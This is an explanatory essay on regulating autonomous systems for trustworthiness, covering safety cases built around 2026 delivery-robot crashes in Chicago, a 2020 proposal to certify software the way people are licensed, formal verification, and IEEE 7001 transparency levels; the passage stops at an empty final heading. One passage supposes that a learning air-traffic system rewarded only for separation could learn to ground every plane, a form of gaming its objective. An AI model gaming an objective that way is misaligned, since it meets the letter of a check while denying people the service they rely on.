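# Regulating autonomous systems for trustworthiness: proposals, explanations and technical assurance

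## Trustworthiness, assurance and explanation: the terms and the kinds of regulation

An autonomous system makes decisions and acts on them without a person supervising each step. Examples include driverless cars, sidewalk delivery robots, some drones, and software agents that carry out tasks on a computer. Regulating such systems for trustworthiness means deciding what their makers must show, what counts as evidence, and who checks it, so that people who ride in them, work with them, or walk past them have reason to rely on them.

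Engineers largely worked out how to assure simpler machines long ago. Smith (2022), in *Inside the Pyramid*, a post for a University of York programme on assuring autonomy, compares an aircraft propeller with automated lane-keeping in a car. A propeller can do harm in a few known ways, and its maker shows that no component failure will cause any of them. Nobody has a complete list of the ways a self-steering car can do harm in traffic. Smith attributes the difficulty to autonomy itself, because decisions pass from people to the system, developers rely on data instead of written specifications, and the surroundings are open and unpredictable. Written rules of conduct offer limited help. *On Specifying for Trustworthiness* (Abeywickrama, Bennaceur et al., 2022) cites Rule 163 of the UK Highway Code, which tells an overtaking driver to return to the left promptly without cutting in. An instructor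 teaches learner drivers what counts as cutting in, but an engineer has to define it or show that the machine has learned it.

### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is an attitude, and trustworthiness is a property. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, philosophers who make this distinction also separate justified trust, which rests on good evidence, from well-grounded trust, which is placed in someone who really is trustworthy. Good evidence can mislead, so a person may have justified trust in something that then fails. Most of these philosophers also hold that trust, unlike mere reliance, can be betrayed. An alarm clock that fails to ring may disappoint its owner, but it doesn't betray them. On that view, "trusting" a robot is a loose way of speaking, and the useful question about a machine is whether the evidence justifies relying on it, whatever people feel about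 it.

Engineers mostly use the word in this thinner sense. Chance, Abeywickrama and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems*, treat trustworthiness as the result of objectively assessing a system against suitable standards. Their survey also finds considerable disagreement about which qualities to assess. One author they cite bases trustworthiness on reliability and accuracy, another group bases it on five ethical principles that include fairness and being easy to understand, and a third scheme focuses heavily on security. Calling a system trustworthy therefore conveys little unless the property and the use are specified. For example, a delivery robot might be safe around pedestrians but leak the video it records of them.

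Opinion research cannot show whether a system deserves trust. The philosopher Onora O'Neill, in *Linking Trust to Trustworthiness*, finds it puzzling that so much work on trust polls people's attitudes without asking whether they are well placed, since trusting the untrustworthy does damage. On 22 and 24 March 2026, delivery robots from two companies crashed into glass bus shelters in Chicago. A few weeks later, according to the GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say* (2026), one of the companies, Serve Robotics, put a jokey apology in the robot's voice on the repaired shelter. The advertisement may have improved the public mood, but it gave people no reason to think that the next robot would detect the glass.

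People's attitudes still matter to regulators, because a safe system does little good if people refuse to use it or switch it off. Abeywickrama and colleagues argue that a system has to be safe and also look safe to the people around it. But regulators should start with evidence of safety, which can support trust, because people's trust in a system doesn't show that it is safe.

### From law to evidence

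The UK government's *Regulation for the Fourth Industrial Revolution* defines regulation as both the rules in legislation and the processes for monitoring and enforcing them. Laws about technology often specify only an outcome, for instance that a product must be safe. Standards, written by expert committees, set out how to meet such a requirement or how to show that a product meets it.

Assurance is the work of producing justified confidence that a system has the required property. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) divides this work into measuring how a system performs, evaluating the results against agreed benchmarks, and communicating the outcome to those who need it. The work may end in certification, in which an independent body determines that the system complies. In the formal vocabulary quoted in the IAF's *What is certification?* (2021), this is a "third-party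 attestation". Certifiers also have to be checked, which is called accreditation. In Britain, a national service, UKAS, does this by assessing whether they are competent and impartial.

In March 2026, for example, the robot maker Simbe obtained certification for its Tally shop robot under the safety standard UL 3300 (Robotics 24/7, *Simbe achieves UL 3300 certification for Tally autonomous retail robot*, 2026). Shopkeepers have to keep customers safe but cannot run the tests themselves. The certificate lets them rely on an assessor, and the standard shows everyone else what the assessor looked for.

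Assurance loses much of its value without standards. As the UK government's introduction puts it, "Without standards we have advice, not assurance." According to the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), technical standards for AI were still developing, no UKAS-accredited organisation issued any of the existing AI assurance certifications, and assessors complained that firms would not give them the information they needed. Chance and colleagues add a deeper problem: most existing standards assume that engineers can fix a system's requirements completely before it goes into operation, which suits a propeller but not a machine that keeps learning. Where the law states only a goal, whoever eventually writes the standard largely decides what the law requires in practice.

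### The safety case

When no test can show whether a system is safe, a regulator can ask its maker to argue that it is. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by a body of evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case* takes this definition from a British defence standard. When the argument covers properties beyond safety, it is called an assurance case. The practice developed in response to industrial disasters such as the Windscale reactor fire of 1957 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988.

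Its parts are simple. A claim asserts something about the system, evidence establishes relevant facts, and an argument explains why those facts support the claim. A doubt that would undermine any of these has the technical name "defeater". Suppose a company wants a city's permission to run a 60 kg delivery robot on the sidewalks. A fragment of its case might look like this:

- Claim: the robot does not expose pedestrians to an unacceptable risk of serious injury.
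- Argument: it seldom hits anything, because three sensors watch for obstacles and each covers for the others; and if it does hit someone, it is moving too slowly to cause serious harm.
- Evidence from crash tests: Paez-Granados and Billard (2022), in *Crash test-based assessment of injury risks for adults and children*, drove a 60 kg robot into the chest of a child-sized dummy. At 3.1 metres per second, a jogging pace, they estimated a 32% probability of serious injury. At 1.5 metres per second, a brisk walk, they found no significant risk.
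- Evidence from use: Coco Robotics, the other company in the Chicago crashes, reports more than a million miles of deliveries before its first incident of that kind.
- Doubt: on 22 March 2026 all three sensors on a Serve robot missed the same pane of glass at the same moment.

The reasoning is more doubtful than the facts. If each sensor misses one obstacle in a thousand and the misses are independent, all three fail together once in a billion obstacles. But if one obstacle in ten thousand is clean glass, and all three sensors miss it together half the time, the robot hits something about once in twenty thousand obstacles, however well each sensor detects everything else. Serve's chief executive, Ali Kashani, called the triple failure unusual, which is true but irrelevant if all three sensors share a blind spot.

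Nor can the evidence on speed carry the claim alone. In 7 of Paez-Granados and Billard's 14 trials with the child dummy, the fall after the collision brought a better-than-even chance of serious head injury, and slow impacts were no safer than fast ones in this respect. The argument needs the robot to avoid people in the first place. (A real reviewer would have another complaint, since the crash tests, the mileage and the sensor failure belong to three different machines.)

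Under Assurance 2.0, a method for building such cases that *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies to AI, the company can defeat the doubt in turn, mitigate it, or reframe it as a residual doubt, perhaps after changing the system. If a significant doubt survives, the case fails. Serve slowed its robots near bus shelters and, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1567*, also updated its perception software and hardware. Slowing down at shelters does not address glass doors and shop windows. Malakhi Hopkins, a University of Pennsylvania researcher, is working on an ultrasonic sensor meant to address the shared blind spot, because sound does not pass through glass as light does.

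All of this depends on somebody raising the doubt, and the company writing the case has little incentive to look hard. Assurance 2.0 calls for deliberately constructing counterclaims to guard against confirmation bias, according to *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024). Gohar (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*, describes the usual search for doubts as unstructured and sorts real defeaters into seven categories to give it some order. *Defeater Cards* (2026) offers a form for recording each doubt, including its severity, its reviewers, when it arises in the system's life and the risk that remains after mitigation. Such tools make neglect easier to spot, but they do not answer every objection to safety cases, including the old one that the cases end up as paperwork nobody uses.

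### Kinds of regulation

The most familiar kind of regulation is type approval, under which a regulator must permit a vehicle design before the maker can sell it. Testers take an example from the production line, measure its braking distance, and pass or fail it. Smith doubts that anyone could write such a test for every safety-relevant behaviour of a complex system, and this is why regulators of complex systems have moved towards safety cases, which use tests as one kind of evidence among several.

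American car regulation relies on self-certification and recall. Makers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issues no approvals, as NHTSA's *OVSC Mission* explains. The agency buys new cars from dealerships, so that it tests what the public gets, and sends them to independent laboratories. An apparent failure starts an investigation that can end in a recall or legal action. NHTSA can also require recalls for safety defects that breach no standard. The system is quick and cheap for makers, but it relies on having standards to test against. The agency's 2013 list of standards includes mirrors, brake hoses, seat belts and child restraints, but does not cover judgement in traffic, which the driver used to supply.

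The law can prescribe conduct or state a goal. Decker (2018), in *Goals-Based and Rules-Based Approaches to Regulation*, uses motorway driving as an example, where "do not exceed 70 mph" is a rule and "drive no faster than is prudent" is a goal. A police officer can enforce the rule with a radar gun, but a driver doing 69 in fog complies with it. The goal covers fog, but the driver and the officer must both judge what is prudent. Both approaches have been blamed for failures. An inquiry into the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island blamed the regulatory system for producing "rule-following automatons", and critics link New Zealand's goal-based building code to leaking walls in about 42,000 homes. Decker found little systematic evidence on which approach performs better, and found that most real regimes mix them.

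Decker also describes management-based regulation, a variant common in food safety. The regulator checks that a firm has planned for its risks and follows the plan, but does not judge the results directly. The equivalent for autonomous systems is a safety management system, the audited processes by which an organisation finds, reduces and monitors risk over a product's life.

Other duties begin once the product is released. Duties to disclose require a firm to hand over information it might prefer to keep. A car maker that discovers a safety defect must notify the regulator, owners and dealers and provide a remedy, as NHTSA sets out in its guidance for manufacturers. In-service monitoring gathers safety data while the system is in use, whether or not anything has gone wrong. Chicago took a modest step in December 2025 by adding a category for delivery robots to 311, its line for residents'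 requests and complaints. That will catch broken glass and blocked sidewalks but probably miss most near-collisions with people. Chance and colleagues also want monitoring built into the machine, with checks that run while it operates and flag any drift towards an unsafe state.

Liability makes a firm pay for harm after it happens. Someone burned by a faulty kettle can sue its maker, and in the European Union they need not prove that the maker was careless. Inside Privacy, a legal blog, reports that a new EU directive extends this regime to software and AI. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) specifies that the directive applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. Liability doesn't require a regulator to foresee the accident, but the victim must connect the harm to a defect, which is harder when the defect is in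 trained software.

### What there is to explain

Nearly every scheme for regulating autonomous systems calls for explanation, which can mean explaining why the system did a particular thing, what it can and cannot do, or why it is considered safe. Transparency is the degree to which people can get the information these explanations need. IEEE 7001, a technical standard, grades transparency separately for different audiences.

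An explanation of a single action gives the reasons for something that has already happened, such as why this robot went through this shelter. Investigators, courts and injured bystanders ask for it most insistently, and users want it on the spot when a car brakes for no visible reason. Serve attributed its crash to the triple sensor failure. Coco gave a different explanation for its own crash two days later, saying that dull light made the glass hard for the sensors to detect and that a remote human operator chose to steer around a post and through the shelter.

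That operator had needed a different kind of explanation beforehand, one covering the system's abilities and limits. Operators and users rely on this kind of explanation most, because they must decide when to step in. Coco has since told its operators never to take a robot through a bus shelter, however clear the way looks. Bystanders need less detail, perhaps only whether the system will stop for them. Regulators need more detail to set the conditions of use.

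Evidence of safety matters to people who must accept or refuse the system as a whole, especially regulators. Chicago's pilot programme ends in May 2027 unless the city council acts, and an explanation of one crash will not help councillors predict how often crashes will happen. Members of the public may also want this evidence. Josh Robertson, a resident, started a petition to pause the programme until the city holds a public hearing.

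In a single case, a court may need explanations of what the machine did, what its maker told people it could do, and what the maker knew about its safety. The maker usually holds the records. The EU directive therefore matters for explanation as well as compensation, because it introduces disclosure obligations for the parties to a lawsuit, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

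## A 2020 proposal to certify autonomous systems as people are licensed

Regulators test a car's brakes and examine its driver, so it is unclear which procedure applies when software does the driving. In *Towards a framework for certification of reliable autonomous systems*, Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020) suggest starting with what a person must show to get a licence, then working out how software could show the same. The six academics considered seven kinds of system, from robot vacuum cleaners to driverless trains, and wrote for regulators as well as engineers. They favour formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for proving that a program meets a precise specification, and much of their proposal is about making specifications precise enough for such proofs.

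### Standards written for human readers

Most standards are written in prose, which works for readers who can fill in what the writer left out, but a verification tool needs statements in formal logic. In 2020 Fisher and colleagues thought it hopeless to expect the available translation software to produce a complete specification from existing standards. One such tool, ARSENAL, had trouble with the different ways English expresses negation. Today's language models translate far better, but translation was only part of the problem. A model can put Rule 163 of the Highway Code into logic, but someone still has to decide how many metres count as cutting in.

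Engineers can also build a model of the system from logs of its real runs and check that model. The certificate then covers only the situations that appear in the logs.

The authors' more fundamental objection is to how certification treats hazards. Current certification tends to assume that a system can fail in a finite number of ways, that engineers can identify all of them beforehand, and that the list will not change during the system's life. These assumptions suit an aircraft propeller reasonably well, but not a robot that looks after someone at home. If the robot learns while it works, its makers also cannot be sure how it will behave. The authors expect that regulators who keep these assumptions will confine autonomous systems to the most static environments.

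### Three layers of decisions

Fisher and colleagues sort a system's decisions into three layers, which they illustrate with flying. In the reactions layer, software responds directly to its surroundings, as an autopilot does when it holds a course. In the rules layer, software applies explicit rules, such as the rules of the air, to an explicit description of the situation. The principles layer takes over when no rule covers the situation or when following the rule would do harm. Pilots call the human equivalent airmanship. Simple machines barely need this layer, since a vacuum cleaner that gets stuck, for example, can switch off.

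Separating rules from principles is the main novelty. A car behind a fallen tree may have to cross to the wrong side of the road. If it can only follow rules, it stays there all day, and if it breaks rules whenever that saves time, no regulator should certify it. Certifiers therefore need to know why a system acted as well as what it did. A car may speed because it has the wrong limit in memory, or because speeding is the only way to avoid a crash, and these call for different responses. (In Germany, the authors note, the law at the time did not allow speeding even to save a life.)

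For the principles layer, the proposal favours programs that store their "beliefs", "desires" and "intentions" as explicit data. Such a program might rank human lives above the aircraft, compute that it cannot save both, and give up the aircraft. Because the ranking and the reasoning appear in the code, a verification tool can examine them.

The authors compare five ways of checking software:

- Model checking explores every state that a model of the system can reach. It either confirms a requirement or produces a counterexample, a step-by-step route to the violation. The result is only as good as the model.
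- In theorem proving, a person builds a proof and a trusted program checks it. This takes the most expertise.
- Static analysis examines code without running it and finds common bugs, but it cannot detect that a function does the wrong job flawlessly.
- Runtime verification monitors the system in operation and flags any breach of a formal requirement. That is too late where even one breach is unacceptable.
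- Testing samples the system's behaviour, and so can never show that bad behaviour is absent.

Every method has weaknesses, and researchers had not yet used any of them widely in the principles layer:

| Layer | Human equivalent | Methods that suit it | What regulators would supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactions | Holding a course | Theorem proving about control stability; model checking of simplified physics; testing | Standard interfaces for sensing and acting in each domain |
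| Rules | Following the rules of the air | All five | The rules themselves, in formal logic |
| Principles | Airmanship | Model checking of programs with explicit reasons; runtime monitors that check options against ethical rules | Principles and an order of priority |

Formal verification is strongest at the rules layer, but the authors knew of no industrial-strength system that already worked at that layer. The table is more a plan for building systems that regulators could check than a method for checking the systems companies were selling.

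### What a licence tests and what it takes for granted

The process for deriving requirements from human licences has four steps.

1. Take what the licence tests and find an equivalent for software. Simulations can cover physical skills such as landing. A written exam will not do for knowledge, because software can memorise answers without being able to apply them, so assessors should set scenarios that call for the knowledge. Where a licence tests ethical judgement, assessors verify the software's ethical rules if it has explicit ones, and otherwise set scenarios for this too.
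2. List what examiners take for granted. Pilots know that passengers need time to fasten their seat belts. They can often tell that a sound is bad without having heard it before, and they do not want to die. A few checks also drop out at this step, since software has no ego to make it resent criticism of its flying.
3. Collect the relevant laws, along with the circumstances that justify breaking them. This means ranking the bad outcomes and deciding which rules are absolute.
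4. Examine the controls that people now use. A cockpit assumes hands, human reaction times and common sense. Designers can have the software operate the existing controls, add a second interface for it, or replace the controls altogether.

Assessors can skip whatever the use makes irrelevant. An autopilot that works only at cruising altitude need not show that it can land.

The list of things examiners take for granted is the most original part of the process and the hardest to finish. No regulation tells pilots to keep checking that the plane still has both wings, because any pilot would notice. Software detects only what its designers equipped it to detect, and Fisher and colleagues point out that not every obvious fault has a sensor. The proposal therefore needs a list of everything people know from being human, even though it starts by rejecting finite lists of hazards. The authors concede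 that their process is an outline and leave open how to handle tacit knowledge such as a pilot's feel for the aircraft.

### An unmanned aircraft

For a parcel-delivery drone flown by software instead of a remote pilot, the makers would test the autopilot in a wide range of realistic flight conditions. To test its knowledge, they might issue a notice closing part of the route, like those pilots must read before a flight, and check whether the drone avoids the closed area. They could go beyond testing by verifying that the software follows the rules of the air. Researchers had already verified a decision-making program for unmanned aircraft against a subset of those rules. Fisher and colleagues regard such verification as necessary but not sufficient evidence.

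The abilities that human licensing takes for granted are a harder problem. In 2010 an engine exploded on a Qantas A380 and set off many seemingly unrelated alerts. A pilot worked out what had happened and landed safely. Software flying the plane would have had to work out the same thing from the same alerts.

The proposal's example of ethical judgement involves a geofence, a virtual boundary that a drone must not cross. If the drone is going to crash, a competent remote pilot knows that it is better to warn air traffic control and cross a geofence around an unpopulated area than to obey the geofence and come down on people. If the software explicitly ranks these outcomes, a model checker can show that it always picks the unpopulated area when its data describe this choice.

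Such a proof is useful, but it does not show that the data are right. A drone with a faulty battery sensor could reason correctly and still cross geofences needlessly. The regulator would also be approving a machine designed to break the law in an emergency, and would have to decide how certain the emergency must be before the exception applies.

Fisher and colleagues suggest that a falling drone should hit a pile of trash rather than the parked car beside it, perhaps by minimising the cost of repairs, with harm to a person ranked as worse than any outcome in which nobody is harmed. Such priorities are harder to set when outcomes are uncertain. Taken literally, this ranking makes a one-in-a-million chance of hurting someone worse than the certain loss of any amount of property. Engineers would more likely give injury a large but finite penalty, but somebody would then have to choose and state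 a number, which a human pilot never has to do.

### What regulators would have to write down

Fisher and colleagues propose that regulators say what they want in far more detail, specifying required behaviour, forbidden behaviour and expected workload. In air traffic control, for example, software must always send an instruction when two planes risk getting too close, should keep the airspace as a whole free of conflicts, and must never direct two planes into each other. Regulators need to state forbidden behaviour because people find it too obvious to mention. Fisher and colleagues also cite the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients doses hundreds of times too high in at least six accidents between 1985 and 1987. Such a machine should never deliver radiation that hospital staff have not activated.

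Workload looks like a detail next to these, but without it the other requirements can become empty. An automated air traffic controller can avoid every conflict by grounding all aircraft. Consider two requirements:

- At all times, every pair of aircraft in the air is at least the minimum distance apart.
- Whenever an aircraft requests take-off, it receives clearance within a set time, barring listed exceptions.

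If every plane is on the ground, there are no pairs to check, so the separation requirement holds, but the clearance requirement fails as soon as the time runs out. A proof of separation alone would therefore be correct but worthless, and a learning system rewarded only for separation might well learn to ground every plane. Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, the report of a 2024 workshop that Fisher attended, warn more generally about systems that are safe only because they are "no longer meaningfully autonomous".

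Choosing the waiting time and the expected traffic is partly a political decision, since a busier sky leaves less margin for error. Under the proposal, regulators would supply these figures, along with the rules for each domain in logical form. The proposal also suggests new standards for assessing software but does not settle who would write them. Expert committees write most standards now, and few regulators employ many logicians.

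### Explanation, secrecy and borders

Fisher and colleagues suggest that explanation in safety-critical systems may need to focus less on telling users why the system did a particular thing and more on telling regulators how it works. They make the point in a single sentence about research needs and cite no study of what either group wants to know. The suggestion follows from the rest of their proposal, because a regulator cannot rely on a proof about software without some understanding of it. Farrell and colleagues add that explanations can show regulators whether the developers tested enough and made sensible simplifications. But they also list users, lawyers and investigators among the people who need explanations, and do not put regulators first.

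Trade secrets will make it hard for regulators to get this much detail. To verify a system, an assessor must know a good deal about its implementation. Automated trading is an extreme case, because the assessor would also need a model of the market, which consists partly of rivals' secret programs. Car makers face a milder version of the problem if they want vehicles of different brands to drive in convoy, because they must share enough information to agree on common behaviour while competing for the same customers.

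A system that crosses borders must comply with each country's laws, which may contradict each other, so the authors call for treaties. Responsibility can be unclear even within a country. Regulators have variously treated home robots as industrial robots, medical devices and ordinary electrical machines.

Another problem is who verifies the verification tools. Theorem proving has an advantage here because it produces a proof that anyone can recheck. A model checker usually reports that a requirement holds without giving the full argument, so the regulator has to trust the tool. Fisher and colleagues present all of these problems as challenges but don't solve them. Trade secrets seem the most damaging to their approach, because most formal verification requires access to a system's internals, while testing does not.

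### Learned components

The approaches described so far work best on software with explicit rules. Many autonomous systems perceive the world through neural networks, which learn their behaviour from training data and contain no written rules for a model checker to examine. Fisher and colleagues list this as an open research question. They suggest monitoring such systems while they run and limiting what they can learn.

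Their licensing process would test software without explicit reasoning by assessing its ethical judgement in scenarios. But elsewhere in the paper they report that they know of no proposals for testing the principles layer. In 2020, then, learned systems would have needed a test that, as far as the authors knew, nobody had worked out.

The licence analogy fits learned systems better than rule-based ones, because nobody can inspect the rules in a seventeen-year-old's head either. The examiner watches a short sample of driving, which is enough because examiners know a lot about people in general. A teenager who stops for a pedestrian will also stop for one carrying an umbrella, but Farrell and colleagues list people carrying umbrellas among the underrepresented cases that cause trouble for machine perception. They also describe a system that mistakes a picture of a person on the side of a moving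 bus for a pedestrian crossing the road.

*Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) keeps the analogy, comparing a self-driving car's certification to a driver's licence as a sign that it has met established standards. Certification is less informative for a machine than for a person, because a machine's passing one scenario is weaker evidence that it will handle the next. Mistakes in certification also spread further, because every copy of a program has the same faults, whereas a bad driver who passes the test is only one driver. According to *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating mission-critical engineering, experience with digital controls in the nuclear industry points to such shared software faults as the main way that several systems fail together.

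Later research has taken two routes. One is to verify the network itself, for instance by proving that small changes to an input cannot change the output. A competition now compares the tools for this. Farrell and colleagues report progress on networks in isolation but regard guarantees about the whole system as an open problem. Part of the difficulty is stating the requirement formally. People understand "avoid collisions with pedestrians", but nobody has a formal definition of how a pedestrian looks to a camera.

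The other route leaves the network unverified and restricts what it can do. In the Simplex architecture, which *GURU* traces to 2001, a decision module hands control to a simpler, verified program whenever the system nears the edge of its safe operating range. Engineers have since applied the design to aircraft flight control and spacecraft. A related technique, the shield, blocks actions that would break a formal safety rule, both while a system learns and after its release. Farrell and colleagues describe an inspection robot in a nuclear plant whose safety system runs in parallel with the control system and is physically separate from it.

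This makes the 2020 proposal much more workable, because a regulator could certify the supervising program, which has explicit rules, unlike the network. The approach works well when the safe range depends on quantities that instruments measure directly, such as altitude or speed, but less well when the supervisor has to detect whether a person is ahead. If it relies on the same network for that, it will miss the people the network misses, much as the three sensors on Serve's delivery robot all missed the same pane of glass.

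Topcu, Bliss and colleagues made a similar distinction in *Assured Autonomy* (2020), the report of a series of American workshops. They thought engineers might formally verify a system's control module but would have to verify neural-network perception statistically. That limits a stricter policy option in *Embodied AI* (2025), under which regulators would allow only systems "quantifiably proven safe". For a robot that sees through a neural network, the proof could be no more reliable than the underlying model of everything its cameras might encounter.

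### The circle of deployment and assurance

Collecting statistical evidence takes many hours of operation. Suppose serious failures occur at random and at a steady rate. After n hours without one, an assessor can claim with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 3/n per hour, because at a higher rate the chance of seeing no failures would be under e⁻³, or about 5%. To claim fewer than one serious failure per million flight hours, an operator needs about three million hours without one. Ten test drones flying eight hours a day would take about a century to reach that total. Ten thousand drones would take under six weeks, but a careful regulator would not permit that many before seeing the evidence.

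Topcu and colleagues describe this as a chicken-or-egg dilemma, because systems need proper assurance before they can be deployed at scale, but complete assurance requires deployment at scale. They think certification could help through "calculated risk-taking". Human licensing already does something similar, since learners drive on real roads before anyone knows they are safe, but with an instructor beside them and restrictions on what they may do. Fisher and colleagues do not discuss this part of the analogy, though it may be the most useful.

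American drone rules have worked rather like a learner's permit. In 2016 the FAA, the US aviation regulator, opened routine commercial flights to drones under 25 kg, provided that they had certified human operators, flew in daylight or twilight, and stayed within the operator's sight. In 2020 Topcu and colleagues reported that only participants in an FAA pilot programme could make commercial drone deliveries. They thought the agency's caution was justified, but that the limits were holding back the testing that could have justified relaxing them. Restrictions reduce the harm a failure can do, but they also limit what flight hours can show, since even a million hours over farmland are weak evidence of how safely a drone would fly over a city.

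Many autonomous systems are developed without involving certifiers. *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (2025) surveyed developers, and only 24% of 41 respondents said their system had gone through certification. Those who named a standard mentioned NASA's, a security guide or one internal to their organisation. The sample is small, but it suggests that in practice the choice is often between deploying a system uncertified and not deploying it.

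After a software update, hours flown by the old version count for less. Topcu and colleagues want developers to verify a design provisionally and then keep re-checking its assumptions. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) likewise treats certifying a snapshot before deployment as a poor fit for systems that change, and proposes keeping the evidence open to inspection and renewal throughout a system's life. People also change after their driving test, but they keep their licences partly because experience usually makes them better drivers. Regulators have no similar general reason to expect retraining to make a network safer.

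## IEEE 7001: a standard that sets transparency by audience

Fisher and colleagues suggested aiming explanations at regulators more than at users. IEEE 7001 covers both, along with three other audiences, and defines levels of transparency for each. IEEE, a professional association of engineers that publishes technical standards, began work on the standard in December 2016 and published it in March 2022 (IEEE, 2022). It is free to download. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes a late draft and the reasoning behind it. Alan Winfield, a roboticist, chaired the working group.

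Winfield and colleagues cite a survey that found transparency in 73 of 84 sets of ethical guidelines for AI, but they complain that the definitions are vague and differ from set to set. The working group wanted requirements that an assessor could mark as present or absent. It defined transparency as the transfer of information from a system or its designers to a particular person. The information must be honest, relevant to the causes of the system's actions, and in a form meaningful to that person. A log file that only an engineer can read may therefore be transparent to the engineer but not to the owner.

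### Five audiences

- Users need to be able to predict the system. Someone with a care robot might ask why it just did something, or what it would do if they fell.
- Bystanders and the wider public need to know that they are dealing with a machine. At the lowest level it identifies itself as one, and higher levels add warnings and information about the data it collects.
- Safety certifiers need evidence that the system meets its specification and that the specification was the right one. They start with documents, and at higher levels get a simulation, the source code or whatever else they need to rerun the tests.
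- Accident investigators need to know what happened around the machine and, ideally, inside its decision-making.
- Lawyers and expert witnesses draw on everything the other audiences get, plus evidence about how the company manages quality and ethical risk.

Each audience has a scale from 0, meaning no transparency, to 5. Level 1 is roughly what a well-designed product already offers or could easily add. The working group deliberately set the higher levels beyond normal practice, and some depended on unfinished research. The table gives two of the scales as they apply to robots. The draft left level 5 for users undefined, so that entry follows the summary of the published standard in *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez, 2025).

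| Level | Users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | A manual that sets out how the robot will behave in different circumstances | A device that records the robot's surroundings before and during an accident, for playback |
| 2 | The manual as an interactive visualisation or simulation | A log, with dates and times, of sensor inputs, user commands and the robot's physical outputs |
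| 3 | A function that answers "why did you just do that?" in text or speech | The same log in an existing open or industry format, plus high-level decisions |
| 4 | A function that answers "what would you do if…?" | The reasons for those decisions as well |
| 5 | Continuous explanation that adapts to the user's needs and situation | Tools that help investigators visualise the log |

The levels for investigators are cumulative, so a robot at level 4 also meets every lower level. In the draft, the levels for users are not cumulative, so a robot could answer "why" questions without having a manual.

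### The recorder

For Serve's bus shelter crash, a level 2 log would show that no sensor detected an obstacle and that the wheels kept turning. Level 3 would add the decision to carry on, and level 4 would add the reason for it, perhaps that the software had classified the space ahead as free. For the Coco crash two days later, a level 2 log would contain the remote operator's commands, but no level covers why the operator thought the way was clear, so someone would have to ask the operator.

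Winfield and the researcher Marina Jirotka had argued in 2017 for fitting robots with an "ethical black box", modelled on the flight data recorder in aircraft. Accident investigators can also use witnesses and security cameras, but neither shows how the software interpreted the scene. Winfield and colleagues overstate the need for a black box when they say that accidents are impossible to investigate without one. The IEEE Standards Association's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* similarly criticises the simple recorders in driverless cars, whose data showed what went wrong but not why. In 2021 cars had a standard log format but robots in general did not, so most robots could not reach level 3. Regulators have since written recorder rules for cars.

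Whether a machine can reach Level 4 depends heavily on how engineers built it. Winikoff and colleagues assessed six systems with their own scoresheet. One was a simulation of search-and-rescue drones programmed with explicit goals and plans, similar to the programs Fisher and colleagues favoured. It answered questions automatically from its logs, so its answers reflected its actual reasons. ChatGPT, which recommended activities to a tourist, could answer many kinds of question, but nothing showed that its answers matched the process that produced its recommendations. A taxi-planning system could give reasons for its plans but not for the actions it had learned through deep reinforcement learning.

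IEEE 7001 requires honesty, but Winikoff and colleagues object that it doesn't address how anyone would know whether an explanation is true. They suggest finding two situations in which the system acts differently and checking whether its explanation for one applies equally to the other. For example, if a robot stops for a dog but drives on towards a cat, the explanation that it stopped "because there was an animal" is incomplete, since it applies to the cat too.

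### Choosing a level

A system complies with the draft if it reaches level 1 for a single audience, and a manual would be enough for that. Winfield and colleagues accept that simply calling a system compliant would therefore be misleading, and want its level reported for every audience.

They recommend using an ethical risk assessment to decide which levels a system needs. The assessment lists the ways the system could harm people, physically or psychologically, and a British standard, BS 8611, sets out a method for it. The greater the possible harm, the higher the levels should be, but they give no rule for converting a hazard into a level.

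Their worked assessment concerns RoboTED, a fictional teddy bear with a chatbot, an internet connection, cameras for eyes, and limbs that let it shuffle and crawl. It goes roughly like this:

1. List the hazards. Someone might trip over the bear or its battery might overheat. A child might become addicted to it or believe that it cares for them, and both child and parents might trust it too much. Hackers might get in, and pictures or voice clips might leak. The bear also keeps no log, so the risk assessment recommends adding a recorder. The remaining steps assume that the maker has done so.
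2. Check what users get. Parents have a manual that covers the risks and how to reduce them, and there is an interactive guide online. The bear meets levels 1 and 2.
3. Check what the public gets. The bear announces that it is a robot when it is switched on or wakes up. That is level 1.
4. Check what certifiers get. The bear has a certificate under a European safety standard for electric toys, and the maker can supply a description of the system and of how it was validated. That is level 2.
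5. Check what investigators get. With the recorder, the bear reaches level 2.
6. Check what lawyers get. The maker can produce its ethical risk assessment, which is level 2.

The bear's highest levels, in that order, are 2, 1, 2, 2 and 2. Winfield and colleagues do not say whether these are good enough. The 1, for the public, looks like the weak point. A visiting child who arrives after the announcement may not know that the bear's eyes are cameras, and information about sensors and stored data is only required at level 2. Since the risk assessment lists privacy as a hazard, a careful buyer could insist on level 2 for the public. The recorder adds to this hazard, because its log of sensor inputs could include pictures and voices of children at home.

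Developers can also use the standard to set requirements before a product exists. In a second example, a company called nextVac plans a robot vacuum cleaner for hospitals and care homes. It talks to staff, facilities managers and cleaning contractors, writes down the levels it wants, drafts a design, assesses the ethical risks, and repeats the process until the design works. It settles on level 2 for users and the public, 3 for certifiers and investigators, and 4 for lawyers. It also records why it went no higher. For instance, the robot has few behaviours and does not learn, so logging the reasons for its decisions seems unnecessary. A hospital could use the same approach in a tender by asking each bidder to state its levels and justify every level it leaves out.

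### What a court needs to know

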